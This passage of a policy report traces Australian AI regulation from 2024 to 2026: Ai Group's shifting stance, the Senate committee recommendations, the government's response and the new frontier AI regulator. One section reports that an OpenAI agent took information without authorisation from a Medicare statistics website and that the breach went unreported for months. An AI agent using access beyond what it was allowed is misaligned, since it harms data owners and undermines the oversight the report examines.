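The manufacturer could argue that its rostering tool was safe because a supervisor enters everyone's school pick-up times, so the rosters allow for caring duties. Under Recommendation 5, that argument would probably fail because rosters affect hours and pay. The company would then have to put someone in charge of compliance, manage the risks, keep records and tell workers that AI was setting their shifts. It would also need a supervisor able to override the tool and a way for workers to complain. The vendor would do most of the technical testing.

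How the recommendations would apply to the manufacturer's emails depends on how one reads Recommendation 3. On the narrow reading, the developer has the new duties and the manufacturer gets better information about the model. On the broad reading, the manufacturer is a deployer of high-risk AI even if it only uses the model to tell customers when their cabinets will arrive. If the manufacturer also trained the model on its old emails, it might count as a developer.

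For this company, the definition of high-risk AI determines whether it has any new duties, while the choice between Options 2 and 3 mainly changes who enforces the rules. Ai Group's request for clear indicators therefore mattered more to small employers than its preferred legal route.

From 10 December 2026, whichever option the government prefers, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests (Australian Government, 2026). The manufacturer would have to check whether this applies to its rosters.

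### How fast to act

Ai Group wanted the rules to start in phases, with more time for SMEs. David Pocock, the independent senator on the committee, supported all the committee's recommendations but thought some should go "further, faster", and he asked the government to prioritise a guardrails bill in the next sitting period (*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, 2024). Parliament can meet both requests by passing a law early and giving small firms a later starting date.

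AIIA was less consistent. In September, AIIA (2024) welcomed the guardrails and urged the government to adopt them quickly, with the aim of having them in place before the next election. A month later, it told the department not to rush into legislation. It may have wanted the guardrails soon without rushing an Act, but making them mandatory would have required some change in the law.

The Coalition senators called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace" but treated an AI Act as a last resort. Quick amendments to existing laws would address both concerns, but the senators proposed none, and the Australian Government later noted that they had offered no alternative recommendations. When Pocock wrote, just before the final sitting week of 2024, the government had not yet introduced a bill. He thought that week might also be the last before an election.

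## What did Ai Group say after the report, and what did the government decide?

Ai Group does not appear to have published a reply to the committee's report of 26 November 2024. In its statements over the following year, it moved away from the framework law it had accepted in October 2024 and towards the view that existing laws were enough. The government took the same view in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and relied on that plan when it answered the committee in April 2026. It changed its position in July 2026, and by November it was promising mandatory standards and a regulator for the companies that build the most advanced AI.

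### Ai Group's statements, December 2024 to December 2025

In December 2024 the government announced a National AI Capability Plan. Ai Group welcomed it and asked for "regulatory certainty", so that businesses would invest in new processes and skills. Willox said small businesses had been slow to take up AI because they worried about cost, training and resources. He described the plan as "released today", but the government had only promised to write one. The government was still working on it with industry in August 2025, according to SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*.

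Almost any law could give firms certainty. An AI Act would tell them what their duties were, but a firm promise not to pass one would also provide certainty. The department's guardrails were still under consideration at the time, but Ai Group did not say whether it wanted the government to go ahead with them.

Ai Group was clearer in 2025 about what it opposed. In Ai Group's *ACTU demand for union-led AI regulatory regime would stifle innovation*, Willox said the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) proposal should get "short shrift" because it would bury industry in red tape. Ai Group also joined ACCI, the Business Council of Australia and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia in rejecting four recommendations from Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's labour market adviser. Under these, the government would have steered the move to AI centrally. The four associations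 liked the agency's approach to AI skills, however.

These disputes were mostly about how much say unions and government should have over AI adoption, so they reveal little about whether Ai Group still wanted a framework law. It did still support some regulation, as the full heading of another of its 2025 releases, *AI adoption will drive productivity*, calls for "sensible regulation".

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, gave Ai Group a better argument in its August 2025 interim report on data and digital technology. *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* (Pollock, 2025) reported that the Commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade and wanted governments to regulate outcomes through existing laws. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) summarised the interim advice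 as a recommendation against mandatory guardrails, which the Commission feared would discourage innovation. But the 4.3% is an estimate of how much AI could add, not of how much guardrails would reduce that gain. Few firms in Ai Group's own 2024 survey had named regulation as a barrier.

Ai Group welcomed the Productivity Commission's advice as "regulating the behaviours, not the technology". Its release is undated and refers only to the Commission's "latest Five Pillars report", but it was probably responding to the August interim report. The release covers data access, privacy rules that put process before outcomes, and digital reporting, which closely match the draft recommendations listed on the Commission's page for *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). According to the same page, the Commission sent its final report to the Treasurer on 10 December 2025. A reply to the final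 report would probably have mentioned the National AI Plan, published eight days earlier.

Willox argued that existing rules already covered many of the risks associated with AI, such as misinformation, discrimination and unfair practices. He said a business may not misrepresent its products, whether on a snake oil box, by fax or with AI. He is right about misleading advertising, where the customer can see the claim and knows who made it, but his argument is less convincing for hiring tools. If software ranks an applicant 80th out of 100, she may never learn that it marked her down for a career break, so she has little chance of using the discrimination law that protects her.

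The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Ai Group called it "pragmatic and impactful" and was pleased that the government "shares our view" that existing technology-neutral laws were "robust enough" to deal with AI's "perceived dangers". Technology-neutral laws apply to conduct whatever tools people use. Ai Group also praised the plan's "measured guardrails", though the plan had left out mandatory guardrails.

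### A change of view or a change of emphasis?

In October 2024, Ai Group backed a blend of Options 1 and 2, which needed both amendments and a framework law. Read literally, its December 2025 statement that existing laws are robust enough is a change of view, because it implies that neither is necessary. Ai Group's tone also changed. In 2024 it accepted that general-purpose models might carry unforeseen risks, but in the 2025 statement it called the dangers "perceived".

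This may be only a change of emphasis. The October submission discussed how to design guardrails because the department had asked about that. Ai Group had already told the House inquiry in June 2024 that workplace relations needed no guardrails, so part of "our view" was at least 18 months old. A short press release also has less room for conditions than a submission.

That explains the tone better than it explains why Ai Group didn't ask for a framework law. It could have welcomed the plan and still asked for shared definitions of high-risk AI, which it had said would bring consistency. Most likely, Ai Group was willing to accept a framework law as a compromise while guardrails seemed to be coming, and had little reason to ask for one once they were not. It had probably been making the case for existing rules since August, so it was not simply copying the government, but the Commission's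 advice was already a sign of where policy was heading.

### The government's answer to the committee

Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the plan as favouring voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to existing laws. The government would not introduce a standalone AI Act. It would set up an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced AI models, share its findings with ministers and regulators, and help them keep the law up to date. The Australian Government wrote that the institute "will not be a regulator". The institute received A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year.

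That line comes from the government's response to the Senate committee, which it tabled in the House of Representatives on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the committee reported. The response groups the committee's recommendations by theme and does not accept or reject any of them individually, so readers have to infer the answers from what the government promised. One part covers Recommendations 1 to 3, 5 to 7 and 12 together, and another covers Recommendations 5 to 7 again under the heading of support for workers.

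| Recommendation | What the committee wanted | What the response offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dedicated AI law for the whole economy | Established laws "remain the foundation"; no AI Act |
| 2 | High-risk AI defined by principles and a list of uses | A "practical and risk-based" approach; no definition or list |
| 3 | General-purpose models on the list | Safety testing of frontier models by the institute; no legal category |
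| 5 | AI that affects rights at work classed as high-risk | Existing workplace laws, which the government will monitor and review |
| 6 | Work health and safety law applied to AI | A review of the model safety laws that is considering AI |
| 7 | Consultation with workers, unions and employers | Continued talks between government, business and unions |

In effect, the government turned down Recommendations 1, 2, 3 and 5. It put off Recommendation 6, leaving the ministers responsible for safety law to decide whether to act once they received the review's findings. It came closest to accepting Recommendation 7. The response, which the industry department coordinated, doesn't explain why the government dropped the mandatory guardrails.

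Part of the Australian Government's reasoning about work was already out of date, because it relied on a Jobs and Skills Australia study based on the capabilities of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The study found that only 4% of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation, and projected that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. The government did concede that the effects were uncertain.

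The government gave small firms much of the practical help that Ai Group had asked for in 2024, but did not impose the duties that the help was meant to accompany. Its response lists editable templates for AI policies, A$17 million for centres that help SMEs adopt AI, and one million free places on a short online course.

### The July 2026 reversal

The policy lasted less than eight months after the plan's release. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory national AI standards, with legislation to follow in early 2027. He also announced a new Office of AI in his department to coordinate the design of the standards. White & Case concluded that the announcement reversed the government's reliance on voluntary standards and existing law.

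At first, the new standards barely addressed the committee's concerns about high-risk AI. The most detailed duties were for data centres, which would have to pay for new power supplies, produce more energy than they used and limit their water use. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) also promised faster approvals and protection for artists, and said the safety priorities would follow in "coming weeks". The government published five of them on 20 July. According to Baker McKenzie, they included a legal duty on AI companies to design their products safely, further privacy reform and "improving AI safety in the workplace".

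Ai Group responded to the July announcement in *AI office should focus on productivity, economy-wide benefits*. Willox said it was sensible to coordinate AI policy from the prime minister's department, and asked the government to say soon whether it would use "a heavy or hidden hand" in regulation. He warned that over-regulation would make Australia less competitive. He also said that data centre investors would go elsewhere if they felt unwelcome, but that operators had to show the community some benefit.

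The statement neither repeats the claim that existing laws are robust enough nor opposes mandatory standards. Ai Group had taken much the same approach in October 2024. It argued about how heavy the rules should be when legislation looked likely, and said Australia didn't need any legislation when it looked unlikely.

### The Medicare breach and the case against relying on existing law

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself, took information without authorisation from a public website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic public inbox (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). The company apologised for the breach and its slow response.

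The breach was a hard case for anyone who thought existing laws were enough. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by The New Indian Express, reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Willox's snake oil seller knows what he is selling, but when an agent does something its developer never intended, a law that depends on a person's intent may not apply to the developer.

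The unions had been making a broader case since 2024, for legislated protections and a regulator with real powers. About a week after the breach became public, the ACTU's new secretary called for mandatory licensing of AI companies, in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (Donnelly, 2026), an article that the Finance Sector Union republished. Licensing would require a company to show that it was safe before it operated, whereas discrimination and consumer law mostly help people after something has gone wrong.

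Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, made a similar point about timing in a speech about the AI Safety Institute. He said consumer protection and ordinary regulation suited AI's near-term risks, but argued that frontier AI was harder because proof of the danger may come too late. The department had given the same reason for covering general-purpose models. This is a good reason to test models early, as the institute was set up to do, but also a reason to doubt that an institute without legal powers is enough. A company could decline to cooperate or, as OpenAI did, wait three months before reporting an incident.

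The breach is weaker evidence for regulating employers, because it involved a developer's failure to control and report on its own system. A firm that buys rostering software would not have caused the breach and could not have prevented it. Someone could accept the critics' case on frontier models and still agree with Ai Group about most AI at work.

Parliament had appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before the breach became public. In October the committee urged the prime minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and to make early access for security agencies a condition of training models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee the company would support mandatory reporting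 of such incidents.

### A regulator for frontier companies

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that the coming legislation would create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. He also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. Some of these commit the government to very little, since the review only asked it to "consider" mandatory reporting and criminal penalties. But the standards announced the same day made reporting compulsory.

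So lists six standards. AI companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the standards change with the technology

Several of these six standards resemble the department's 2024 guardrails on accountability, risk management, security and testing. But none of them matches the guardrails on human oversight, telling people when AI is making decisions about them, or letting them challenge the result. The standards also apply only to frontier AI companies, which government documents define by the sophistication of their models. They don't cover everyone who develops or deploys high-risk AI, so the supermarket with a hiring tool would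 have no new duties.

The result is closer to Recommendation 3 than to the Senate committee's other recommendations. It would put the makers of powerful models under dedicated legislation, but it has no list of high-risk uses and no rule for AI that affects rights at work. Limiting the duties to the most capable models also partly meets Ai Group's 2024 request for indicators of capability. Ai Group made its July statement before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the statement doesn't show what the association thinks of the regulator.

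The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* praised the announcement but said workers also needed protection from companies that use AI to cut jobs or intensify work. It pointed out that Qantas had announced 850 job cuts the same day while speeding up its use of AI. The six standards for model developers would not have affected those cuts.

The joint committee published its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. It had heard that staff often feel managers impose AI on them, and it asked the government to encourage earlier consultation, before a tool is introduced, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also wanted more help for SMEs, which it found were short of the money and capacity to adopt AI. By early December 2026, none of the recommendations had become law, and the government had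 not said what "improving AI safety in the workplace" would require of employers, the part of its program that matters most to Ai Group's members.
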